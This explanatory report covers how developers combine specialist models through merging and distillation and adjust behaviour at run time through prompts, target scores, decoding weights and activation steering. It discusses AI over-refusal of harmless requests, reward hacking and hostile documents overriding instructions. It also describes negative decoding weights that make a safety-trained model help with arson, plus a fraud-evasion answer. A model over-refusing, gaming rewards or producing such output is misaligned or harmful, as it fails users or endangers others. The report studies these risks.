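Developers can train a separate specialist model for each group of objectives and then combine the specialists, and several companies built their assistants this way in 2026. The combined model can score nearly as well as each specialist on that specialist's own tests. To adjust objectives independently, a developer would also need to retrain one specialist and recombine the models without changing anything else. There is much less evidence on whether this is possible.

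### Why split the work?

According to *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast with notes from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mixing mathematics, coding and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Training the skills separately also lets different teams make progress at the same time. Lambert says Olmo 3's recipe was simple partly because its developers' organisation could handle only so much complexity.

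*Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026), which describes a 314-billion-parameter model, gives more specific reasons for training separately. The model's tasks fell into 13 domains with their own graders. Some graders took much longer than others, and rewards varied more in some domains. The engineers also expected that mixing unrelated rewards would link faults that otherwise arise separately. They grouped the domains into six GRPO jobs and trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, with SFT. They don't report trying a single run across all the domains, so the decision to split them was an engineering judgement rather than an experimental result.

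Their chat specialist was trained in a separate job with its own reward. A Korean answer earned nothing if it broke any of a list of rules, including those against needless English and impolite wording. An answer that passed earned 0.5 if it had fewer than 256 tokens, 1.5 if it had between 512 and 1,023, and 1 at other lengths. The same reward would be harmful in the mathematics job, where a good solution may need thousands of tokens. Because the jobs are separate, nobody has to work out how the two rewards interact during training.

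Developers divide the objectives differently. Motif Technologies' chat specialist covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety, so a developer trying to reduce medical refusals would still have to balance helpfulness against safety when training that specialist. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, with separate ones for human preference, safety, instruction following and abstention (declining to answer when unsure). That design postpones the conflict between helpfulness and safety until the specialists are combined.

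### Averaging the parameters

The cheapest way to combine two models is weight merging, which averages their parameters. If a developer trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for safety, the merged model is

θ = (1 − λ) · θ(helpful) + λ · θ(safe)

where θ stands for all the parameters and λ is between 0 and 1. If some parameter is 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, it is 0.65 at λ = 0.25. Merging takes no training, and the result is no larger than either original.

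Alexandre Ramé and colleagues applied this idea to alignment in 2023 under the name rewarded soups. They trained one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and averaged the copies. The averaged models often did about as well as models trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. Cohere used merging in production for Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model released in 2025. Its teams trained expert models for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, merged them after SFT and again after reinforcement learning, and then trained the merged model further on preferences.

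The copies need a common starting point because networks trained from different random starts can store the same skill in different parameters, and averaging them would then disrupt the skill in both. Even with a common start, merging works only if a model gains much of a skill when its parameters have moved only part of the way to the specialist's.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this with six specialists trained from one 35-billion-parameter model. They averaged the starting model and all six specialists equally, which is the same as

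start + (1/7) · (the sum of the six specialists' changes)

so each specialist's change shrinks to a seventh of its original size. For business understanding that was enough, and the merged model kept 74% of the specialist's gain. For general reasoning and agent tasks, the merged model was worse than the starting model. When the researchers moved the parameters gradually from the starting model towards each specialist, those two skills improved little, or even got worse, until the parameters were close to the specialist's.

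Merging did much better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which merged five specialists in image understanding and related skills, weighting each specialist's changes to the base model by one fifth. The base model averaged 58.1 across five domains, and the merged model averaged 67.6. A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would average 70.9, so merging closed 74% of the gap between the base model and that score. But two of the specialists had already been trained in several domains, and one of them scored 68.4 without merging.

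Liang and colleagues attribute their poor merging results to how far their specialist models had moved from the starting model during extensive SFT and reinforcement learning. That may be right, but Chang's specialists were also trained with both. Developers can't yet predict whether averaging will work, so they have to try it, which takes little compute.

### Learning from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines specialists through training. The specialists become frozen teachers, and a new copy of the model, the student, learns from them in five steps:

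1. The program takes a prompt and chooses the teacher for that kind of task.
2. The student writes a response.
3. The teacher processes the student's response and gives, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new responses.

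The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the loss at one position is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

summed over the vocabulary. It is called reverse because the student's probabilities come first, whereas older distillation methods usually put the teacher's first. Suppose the student is about to begin its answer to the question about two painkillers, and the teacher is a specialist trained to refuse less.

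| Next token | Student p | Teacher q | p · log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss is 0.78, and most of it comes from "Sorry", to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher does not. If the student's probabilities changed to 0.20 for "Sorry" and 0.70 for "Yes", the loss would fall to 0.05.

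Some developers, such as Motif Technologies, calculate the loss only for the token the student wrote. That token's multiplier is log q − log p, which is −1.79 for "Sorry" and 0.98 for "Yes". Averaged over the student's own choices, the multiplier is the same 0.78 with its sign reversed, but individual samples are noisier. In a test by Chang and colleagues, 50 updates with the single-token version raised the average score by 0.5 points, while versions that compared at least the 16 most likely tokens raised it by 1.7 to 2.0.

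The student could instead imitate the teachers' responses, as in SFT, but it would then get no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. When Chang's team replaced the student's responses with fixed ones from the teachers, the final score fell from 69.8 to 68.6.

This final stage often has no reward. Upstage left rewards out deliberately because distillation needs only one response to each prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group, and because the student then has no reward to hack. Upstage accepted that the student would be less likely to surpass its teachers. Leaving out rewards also removes a control for developers, who cannot raise the weight on over-refusal during distillation and have to change a teacher, the prompts or the choice of teacher for each prompt instead.

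### From MiMo-V2-Flash to Nemotron 3 Ultra

In notes he prepared with AI assistance, Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the method in January 2026. Xiaomi gave the model general SFT, trained about six teacher models for different domains, and distilled them into one student.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already been training specialist models. For DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, it trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their outputs, and finished with a mixed GRPO run. For V4, released in April 2026, Interconnects reports that DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and multi-teacher distillation. DeepSeek calculated the distillation loss over the full vocabulary.

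NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, was also distilled from more than ten teachers, in two rounds, with refreshed teachers in the second. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered. This protects skills that nobody is trying to improve, much as a reference model does in reinforcement learning.

Teachers are harder to learn from when training has moved them far from the student. Liang's team measured how close they were by listing the 32 most likely next tokens for the student and the teacher at each position and calculating the share that appeared on both lists. The overlap was 68.8% for general reasoning and 85.5% for perception. Although the average of all the models was a poor final model, starting the student from it raised the overlap for every teacher and increased the share of the specialists'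 gains that distillation recovered from 71.4% to 91.3%. Chang's team also mentions a short round of SFT before distillation as a remedy for teachers from separate pipelines.

### Beam's two teachers

Reflection AI used only two teachers for Beam, its coding and reasoning specialist (the agentic teacher) and its safety and helpfulness specialist (the alignment teacher). The engineers first trained the student with SFT on both teachers' training data and on responses the teachers generated. SFT alone did not recover both teachers' performance, so they added distillation, with 512 tasks and eight responses per task in each step.

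For some tasks, the program chose the teacher at random for each response, with these probabilities:

| Task | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding, terminal work and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning only | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following | 50% | 50% |
| Long documents and questions grounded in sources | 50% | 50% |
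| Conversation, factual calibration, model identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

These probabilities are a kind of objective weight. If the agentic teacher, with probabilities q₁, has routing probability r and the alignment teacher has probabilities q₂, the average loss at one position is

r · KL(p ‖ q₁) + (1 − r) · KL(p ‖ q₂)

The minimum is at p proportional to q₁ʳ · q₂¹⁻ʳ, by the same argument that gave the best policy for DPO's objective. For a choice between two actions, the student's log-odds are then the weighted average of the teachers' log-odds. Suppose the agentic teacher asks a clarifying question 10% of the time and the alignment teacher 50%. The ideal student asks 25% of the time at r = 0.5 and 21% at r = 0.6. A developer can therefore change the balance by rerunning the distillation, without retraining either teacher.

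Response length acts as another, less visible weight. Beam's loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so an agent attempt with 20,000 tokens counts 100 times as much as a conversational answer with 200. Liang's team found that such averaging cut the share of gains recovered by 30.6 percentage points, compared with giving each teacher equal weight. Chang's team also averaged over tokens and had good results, and when it tested another method's balancing mechanisms, they lowered the score. The effect evidently depends on the project, but a developer whose safety answers are short should check how much weight those answers get.

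The table compares the merged Beam model with its teachers on some of the published tests. A dash means Reflection AI gives no score for that teacher.

| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service with tools) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
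| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

On 11 of the 15 tests, the merged model beat the highest-scoring teacher listed. The largest gain was in banking. Reflection AI lists only the alignment teacher for those tasks, but the agentic teacher's skills probably helped.

Safety did not transfer as closely. Although the alignment teacher supervised every response to a safety prompt, distillation passed on only part of what it had learned in reinforcement learning. Roughly two-fifths of the teacher's increase in refusals of harmful requests carried over, but only about a sixth of its decline in answers to harmless ones. This was a good result for Beam, but if a developer retrains a teacher to refuse less, only part of that change may reach the deployed model.

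Reflection AI also tested for what it calls split-braining, in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and saw no significant drop in reasoning. But models sometimes did not respond to small changes to these prompts, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the behaviour associated with the alignment teacher. The company does not report how often this happened.

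The result matters because a single conversation can mix several training categories. For example, a user may ask about a drug interaction in the middle of a long coding session. If the session's style triggers behavior learned from the agentic teacher, the training on medical answers may have less effect. A developer should test the same medical questions both in ordinary chat and inside agent tasks.

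### How does distillation compare with merging and mixed training?

Liang's team ran the broadest comparison of ways to combine the same specialists. Recovery is the combined model's gain over the starting model, as a share of the specialists' average gain.

| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| SFT on the specialists' correct responses | 70.48 | 10.7% |
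| Equal averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Best merging method | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each on its own tests | 73.67 | 100% |

Plain distillation recovered less than the best merging method. The full recipe did much better by merging first, with an average, and then distilling. It also chose prompts that a specialist could handle but the student could not, and kept a frozen copy of the average as an extra teacher. Removing that copy cut recovery by 30.5 percentage points. These differences look large because recovery is measured against the specialists' average gain, which was only 3.57 points, so ten percentage points of recovery equal about 0.36 points on the tests. None of the six specialists was for safety or over-refusal.

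Chang's team also got its best results by merging first and then distilling. Fifty distillation updates raised the merged model's score from 67.6 to 69.8. Continuing to 200 updates did not improve the score, although the loss kept falling. The same distillation from the base model reached only 66.5 after 50 updates.

It is harder to tell whether separate training beats a single run on all the objectives. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, compared the two on four kinds of reasoning puzzle. Mixed reinforcement learning trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all four at once. Distillation trained the same model from four specialists with 4 billion parameters each. The scores for the trained students are averages over five points during training.

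| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own puzzle | 44.65 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 43.10 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 47.68 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 58.77 |

Distillation improved quickly and then levelled off near the specialists' average, while mixed training improved more slowly but ended higher. The student was twice the size of its teachers, so imitating them kept it from doing as well as it could have. This limit should matter less when the teachers and student are the same size, as in Beam. The comparison also leaves out the training of the four specialists, so it understates how much training distillation required.

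The last row keeps the reward and uses the teachers only to strengthen part of each update. If g is the gradient from the reward and d is a direction of length 1 showing how reinforcement learning changed the teacher, the update uses

g + λ · (d · g) · d

With λ = 0.5, g = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), the result is (4.5, 1). The part of the update along the teacher's direction grows by half, and the rest stays the same. The student therefore learns faster where the teacher's training is informative, but the reward still defines improvement. The student surpassed all four specialists. This method needs a working reward for every objective during the final stage, a complication that Upstage avoided.

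Puzzles with checkable answers don't conflict with each other the way helpfulness and safety do. No experiment here compares an assistant trained jointly on helpfulness and safety to one built from separate specialists with the same total compute, so the main argument for splitting the two objectives remains untested.

### What the extra stage costs

Each specialist's pipeline is simpler than one run with every reward, and a developer can test each specialist before combining them. Testing them separately also makes faults easier to trace. If the alignment teacher refuses a harmless medical question, its rewards or data need correcting. If the teacher answers but the combined model refuses, the distillation is probably at fault.

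The whole system, however, needs more models and another stage of training. The distillation itself can take little compute. It took 89 H200 GPU-hours in Chang's main run and 550 H100 GPU-hours in Liang's, though neither figure includes training the specialists. Compute also depends on the software. Chang's team needed 296 GPU-hours for the same number of updates with another group's published code.

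Storing and running the teachers is harder when the models are large. Upstage had twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each, or three trillion in total. It kept them in ordinary computer memory and loaded one at a time onto a dedicated set of GPUs, grouping responses by teacher to reduce swapping. Each response needs only one teacher, so using twelve takes no more computation than using one.

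The full-vocabulary loss was also difficult to handle because the teacher's probabilities over 196,608 tokens took about 26 gigabytes for a small batch. The engineers instead sent the teacher's internal representation of each position, which has only 4,096 numbers, and recalculated the probabilities in small blocks on the student's GPUs. Reflection AI did much the same. None of this machinery is needed after training, because users need only the final student.

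### Has anyone replaced just one teacher?

A developer using Beam's design who wants fewer medical refusals could change the over-refusal reward, retrain only the alignment teacher and repeat the distillation with the old agentic teacher. There is some reason to expect fewer side effects than in a single run, because the unchanged teacher would still supply a target for every token on coding prompts. Those targets would counter drift in coding even if no reward measured the skill involved. But on instruction-following prompts, which the two teachers share, the change would affect the student directly.

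None of the companies or research teams described here, including Reflection AI, reports this experiment. A convincing version would need several distillation runs from the old pair of teachers and several from the new pair. NVIDIA used refreshed teachers in its second round, but that doesn't show what happens when only one teacher changes.

The closest evidence is a repair that Liang's team made to its combined model, which had reached only 96.9% of the specialist model's score on general reasoning. The team averaged the combined model with that specialist and ran ten more updates, which took 35 GPU-hours. The general reasoning score rose to 99.6% of the specialist's, but business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by about a point.

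The repair did less damage when the domain specialist also served as a teacher. Averaging in the reasoning specialist had moved the model away from the domain specialist. Domain reasoning fell from 100.2% of the domain specialist's score to 96.6% when the extra updates left that specialist out, but only to 98.9% when they included it. A developer who trains objectives separately should therefore keep every old teacher and its prompts, because a later change to one skill may require supervision from the others again.

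## Can the balance be set after training has ended?

A developer can adjust a model without retraining it by changing its prompt, its token probabilities or its internal activity. One model can then serve customers who want different balances between, say, caution and helpfulness. Earlier training limits how far these methods can change the model's behavior, and several of them add a lot of computation to every response. Only system prompts are widely used in products.

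### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt adds little computation, because the model only has to process some extra tokens and a provider can store that work and reuse it across requests. A company that sells one assistant to a hospital and a bank could put a line about discussing drug doses in the hospital's system prompt and leave it out of the bank's.

The line works only because post-training taught the model to follow instructions. Developers also have to train the model to handle conflicting instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 to follow the system prompt when a user's message or a web page contradicted it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the business deploying the model, then the user's. A business can therefore change the model's default behaviour but can't lift OpenAI's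 restrictions.

Models don't follow these rankings perfectly. On IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions from early 2025, the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Current models probably do better, but as Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design*, instructions and ordinary text still reach the model through the same input. The model infers what should come next from everything in its context, so a long conversation or a hostile document can outweigh a single instruction at the start.

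An instruction can also change behaviour it doesn't mention, as Hunter and colleagues found when they used prompts alone to strengthen a trait. An instruction to be "slightly more cautious" also doesn't specify how large the change should be.

### Models that accept target scores

Training can give a model numerical settings that users can adjust later. In *SteerLM*, a paper from NVIDIA, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with responses that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. A model trained on those ratings then labelled further conversations. During SFT, each example included these numbers alongside the prompt and response, so the model being fine-tuned learned to associate the numbers with kinds of response. Users of the finished model put the numbers they want in the prompt.

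On 100 prompts likely to provoke offensive answers, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average score from an automated detector only from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of that rise came between settings 0 and 3. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke at settings up to 6, the model responded that it didn't know any, but at 9 it told one.

One reason may be that SteerLM is trained without checking whether new responses match the requested numbers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version that samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards those that match the numbers better.

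*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ratings with scores from several reward models. The user weights each objective, and a formula turns the weights into target scores that go in the prompt. With two objectives, an objective weighted at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the training data as its target. A smaller weight w puts the target a fraction 2w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. If scores run from −3 to 3, weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness give targets of 3 and −0.6.

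Training Llama 2 7B this way took 54 GPU-hours, or 153 with two extra rounds on the model's own responses. PPO took 1,477 GPU-hours for five fixed weightings, or about 295 each. Even with the extra rounds, the adjustable model needed about half the compute of a single PPO run, and it achieved better trade-offs according to the reward models used in training. At run time, the method adds only a few tokens to the prompt.

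*Conditioned Language Policy* applies the same idea to reward-based fine-tuning, training a model for many trade-offs at once so that the user can choose one later. Castillo and colleagues start earlier, in pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a second input with a vocabulary of 844 text features. During pretraining, this input lists some features that the next stretch of text has and some that it lacks, and the model learns to rely on the list. After training, a developer can use the input to request a feature or rule it out, and nothing in the conversation can change that request.

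Mancelle-3B was competitive with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in how strongly it could be steered, even though Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had more than 20 times as much training data. Mancelle-3B was also much more robust to prompts designed to counteract the steering. But a developer has to choose this design before pretraining and can't add it to a finished assistant.

### Mixing the probabilities of several models

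A developer who already has a separate model for each objective can combine their predictions while they generate text. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this multi-objective decoding. Every model reads the same text, and the program multiplies their probabilities for each possible next token, after raising each probability to the power of that model's weight. With two models and weight w on the first, the mixture is

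π(t) ∝ π₁(t)ʷ · π₂(t)¹⁻ʷ

Suppose a user asks, "Can you help me work out a safe dose?", and the next token must be "yes" or "no". The weight in the table applies to the helpful model.

| Next token | Helpful model | Cautious model | Product, w = 0.5 | Mixture, w = 0.5 | Product, w = 0.25 | Mixture, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.424 | 0.60 | 0.291 | 0.38 |
| "no" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.283 | 0.40 | 0.476 | 0.62 |

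The products at w = 0.5 sum to 0.707, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At w = 0.25 the total is 0.767, and "no" becomes the more likely answer. Beam's distillation trained its student towards the same kind of mixture. Distillation fixes the weight in advance, whereas this method lets the developer change it for every request but requires running every model.

The formula follows from the one behind DPO. If each model is the best policy for its own reward, with the same reference model and β, its probabilities are proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Raising the two models' probabilities to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplying them gives π₀ · exp((w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂)/β), which is the best policy for the weighted reward. This is exact for whole responses, but Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time, which they acknowledge may reduce quality.

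Their method earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters when an assistant had three equally weighted objectives. PPO, retrained for each weighting, still balanced harmlessness and humour better than their method did. They also mixed three Tülu 2 models, one for code, one for safety and one for general quality.

| Weights on code, safety and general models | Coding score | Maths score | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
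|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
| General model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 0.58 |

The mixing weights had a large effect that a developer could not have predicted from the separate models. At roughly equal weights, the mixture was worse at coding than any of the three models alone, but with a weight of 0.75 on the code model, it was better than all of them.

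A single weight also applies to dangerous requests. Suppose that for a question about poisoning someone, the helpful model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and the cautious model gives it 0.01. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the mixture's chance of helping with the safe dose from 38% to 60%, but it also triples the chance of a "yes" to the poisoning question, from 3% to 9%. A developer who wants only the first change has to set different weights for different kinds of prompt or go back to training.

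### Adding a reward at each token

GenARM, from Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, leaves the main model as it is and adds smaller reward models. An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, so it can't reliably judge which token should come next. Theirs is itself a language model, and its log-probability for each token serves as the reward for that token. They train it on preference pairs so that these rewards add up to more for the chosen response than for the rejected one. With reward models q₁ and q₂ and adjustable weights α₁ and α₂, the program samples from

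π(t) ∝ π₀(t) · q₁(t)^(α₁/β) · q₂(t)^(α₂/β)

If q₁ penalises needless refusals, raising α₁ takes effect on the next response. Earlier methods generated possible continuations to score them. One took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 7.3 seconds for GenARM.

In a test with a single overall preference, GPT-4 judged GenARM's responses better than a DPO model's in 48% of comparisons and worse in 45%. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model also recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the large model with DPO. That would help a developer who can run a large model but can't afford to train it.

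Reward models trained separately can conflict, so *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single reward model that takes the weight given to each objective as an input. GenARM's results clustered at some balances between helpfulness and harmlessness and left gaps at others, while PARM's were spread more evenly. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) changed how the weights act inside the reward model and reported a 30.2% improvement in a measure of how well responses match the weights.

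That measure, the mean inner product, can be higher for a model that doesn't respond to the weights than for one that does. It multiplies each objective's score by its weight, adds the results and averages these sums over the settings. A model that scored 2 on both objectives at every setting would average 2, even though changing the setting had no effect. A model whose scores closely followed the weights, moving from (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2), would average only 1.67.

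An intermediate setting may not give a sensible compromise either. Lin and colleagues show PARM's answers to a user who wants to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The model explains how when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when all of it is on harmlessness. At equal weights, it offers steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught" and then recommends accurate claims and legal advice. Lin and colleagues count this kind of answer as both helpful and harmless, but few developers would choose that wording.

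Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, try to avoid trading safety against other goals. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, find the parameters that changed most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. A reward model like PARM's then guides the edited model, with separate weights for empathy, sensitivity, avoiding judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness. They call the subtraction a hard constraint, but it can only make harmful answers less likely.

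On the paper's own benchmark, the method scored 0.829 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.693 for stating the weights in the prompt. With Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.724 and 0.625. These scores are again mean inner products, calculated with the same reward models that labelled the training data, so they probably overstate the method's advantage over a prompt.

More objectives also make the balance harder to achieve. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method that protects whichever objective is doing worst. The method beat equal weighting throughout, but both performed worse as the number of objectives rose towards ten.

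### Steering internal activity

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A program writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, collects the model's responses, and averages the internal activity for responses with and without the trait. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector v. To adjust the trait, the developer changes the activity h at one layer to

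h + α · v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The extra arithmetic is negligible, but the developer needs access to the network's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

The researchers tested vectors for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reduced it, but strong steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. They got better results by steering toward the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, on data that would normally have instilled it. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the parameters. When the researchers then removed the vector, the trait stayed weak and the models lost little general ability.

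Prompting is a simpler run-time control than activation steering. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which steering vectors performed poorly compared with prompting and fine-tuning. A developer who wants an assistant that flatters users less should probably try a system prompt first. Persona vectors may be more useful for protecting a training run.

### What an adjustable model costs to run

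The table counts the models needed for three objectives.

| Method | Models to train | Models to run for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging specialists' parameters | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 3 | 3 |
| GenARM | 3 reward models | Main model and 3 reward models |
| PARM or UniARM | 1 reward model | Main model and 1 reward model |

Lin and colleagues used 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to guide a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Generating 512 tokens took 48 seconds with three reward models and 39 seconds with one. By parameter count alone, three reward models add 47% to the main model's arithmetic and one adds 16%.

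This extra computation recurs with every response, whereas a developer retrains only once. The DPO run by He and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 19 GPU-hours. If a service spends 100 GPU-hours a day generating text with such a model, a reward model of equal size would add roughly another 100. Within five hours, the added computation would exceed that of the DPO run. Retraining therefore uses less compute when the developer needs one stable balance. If 50 small customers each want their own balance, the developer would need 50 runs, or about 935 GPU-hours, and would have to store and test 50 models, so a run-time setting makes more sense.

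### Who should choose the setting?

A developer can test one fixed model thoroughly, but not every setting of an adjustable one. Three weights that add up to 1, set in steps of 0.1, give 66 combinations, and five weights give 1,001. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each give ten million. The coding scores in the Tülu mixtures show that testing each objective's model separately isn't enough.

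Much of this research assumes that the user sets the weights, as *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) does. That is reasonable for length or humour, but a user could also turn off caution. Multi-objective decoding also allows negative weights. When Shi and colleagues gave a safety model a weight of −4 and a helpfulness model a weight of 5, the mixture enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. In the safe-dose example, weights of 2 and −1 would raise the probability of "yes" to 99.7%. Anyone who controls the weights can therefore use a model trained to avoid harm to produce harmful answers.

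Yang and colleagues warn that users could request harmful target scores and recommend extra checks and filters. Dong and colleagues suggest limiting some settings to users who can show an acceptable reason for needing them, such as writing a hostile character in a game. NVIDIA took a similar approach in late 2023, when it released a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM chat model and hosted a version for the public to try. The advertised settings included creativity, complexity and verbosity, but not toxicity.

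That release is the clearest case of a model with trained numerical settings reaching the public. Anthropic briefly offered a public demonstration of activation steering in May 2024, using a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because its internal feature for the bridge had been amplified. For multi-objective decoding, GenARM and its successors, the published evidence comes from research experiments, mostly on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Commercial services routinely use system prompts, and OpenAI has used them for ChatGPT's personalities and for emergency fixes.

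## What have developers chosen, and what reasons have they given?

Since 2023, the published recipes for leading models have moved from PPO towards DPO and then to large-scale reinforcement learning, often with several specialist models. Small teams and fully open projects still use DPO. Developers usually explain their choice of method in a sentence or two and seldom publish an experiment that changes only the method.

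### Meta's three recipes

Meta trained Llama 2 (July 2023) with several rounds of human feedback, using rejection sampling and then PPO in the later rounds. According to the Llama 2 paper, many of the team had at first preferred to train on answers written by people, but reinforcement learning proved effective, partly because of its "cost and time effectiveness". DPO had been published less than two months earlier, so Meta was not choosing between DPO and PPO.

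Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3. In each of six rounds, it trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, kept the best for SFT and finished with DPO. The Llama 3 paper says that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better" than PPO, especially at following instructions, but gives neither the PPO scores nor the compute figures. Meta also had to exclude formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because they had made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, and add an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

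Training Llama 3 still required a reward model and new samples in every round, so Meta simplified the algorithm much more than the pipeline. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, call this "a complex multi-stage recipe with simpler optimizers".

For Llama 4 (April 2025), Meta used a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta said in its announcement that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of its SFT data, which it judged too easy, and kept DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta had now cited quality as a reason both for leaving online reinforcement learning and for returning to it. Both reasons may be right, because the first concerned instruction-following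 and the second concerned tasks with checkable answers, but Meta published no comparison that would settle either.

### Why Ai2 kept DPO

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed Tülu 3 (November 2024) to beat Llama 3's post-training with a much smaller organisation. Ai2 trained the model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. It applied the recipe to OLMo 2 a month later and kept the three stages in the same order for Olmo 3, its reasoning model of November 2025.

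In the Interconnects podcast, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, attributes its simple recipe partly to Ai2's limited organisational capacity. The team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding the one DeepSeek had published that January. Lambert considers this approach easier but thinks its best possible results are worse. He also doubts that DeepSeek's approach would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3. This account is a participant's recollection, and Lambert says that papers never explain very explicitly how an organisation's structure affects its recipe.

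Ai2 has published more evidence than most developers. The Tülu 3 paper reports that PPO, without much tuning, reached average scores similar to DPO's but used much more compute. For Olmo 3, Ai2 found that DPO helped where further SFT did not. These tests support having a DPO stage, but they don't show that Ai2's three-stage sequence beats a recipe built mainly on reinforcement learning.

### Recipes built around reinforcement learning

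DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) changed what other developers tried to copy. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only GRPO, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, the company used a small SFT stage, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected samples and a final round of reinforcement learning. None of these stages used DPO. Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 researcher, says on the podcast that DPO then began to disappear from the leading recipes, although preferences remained one of the rewards.

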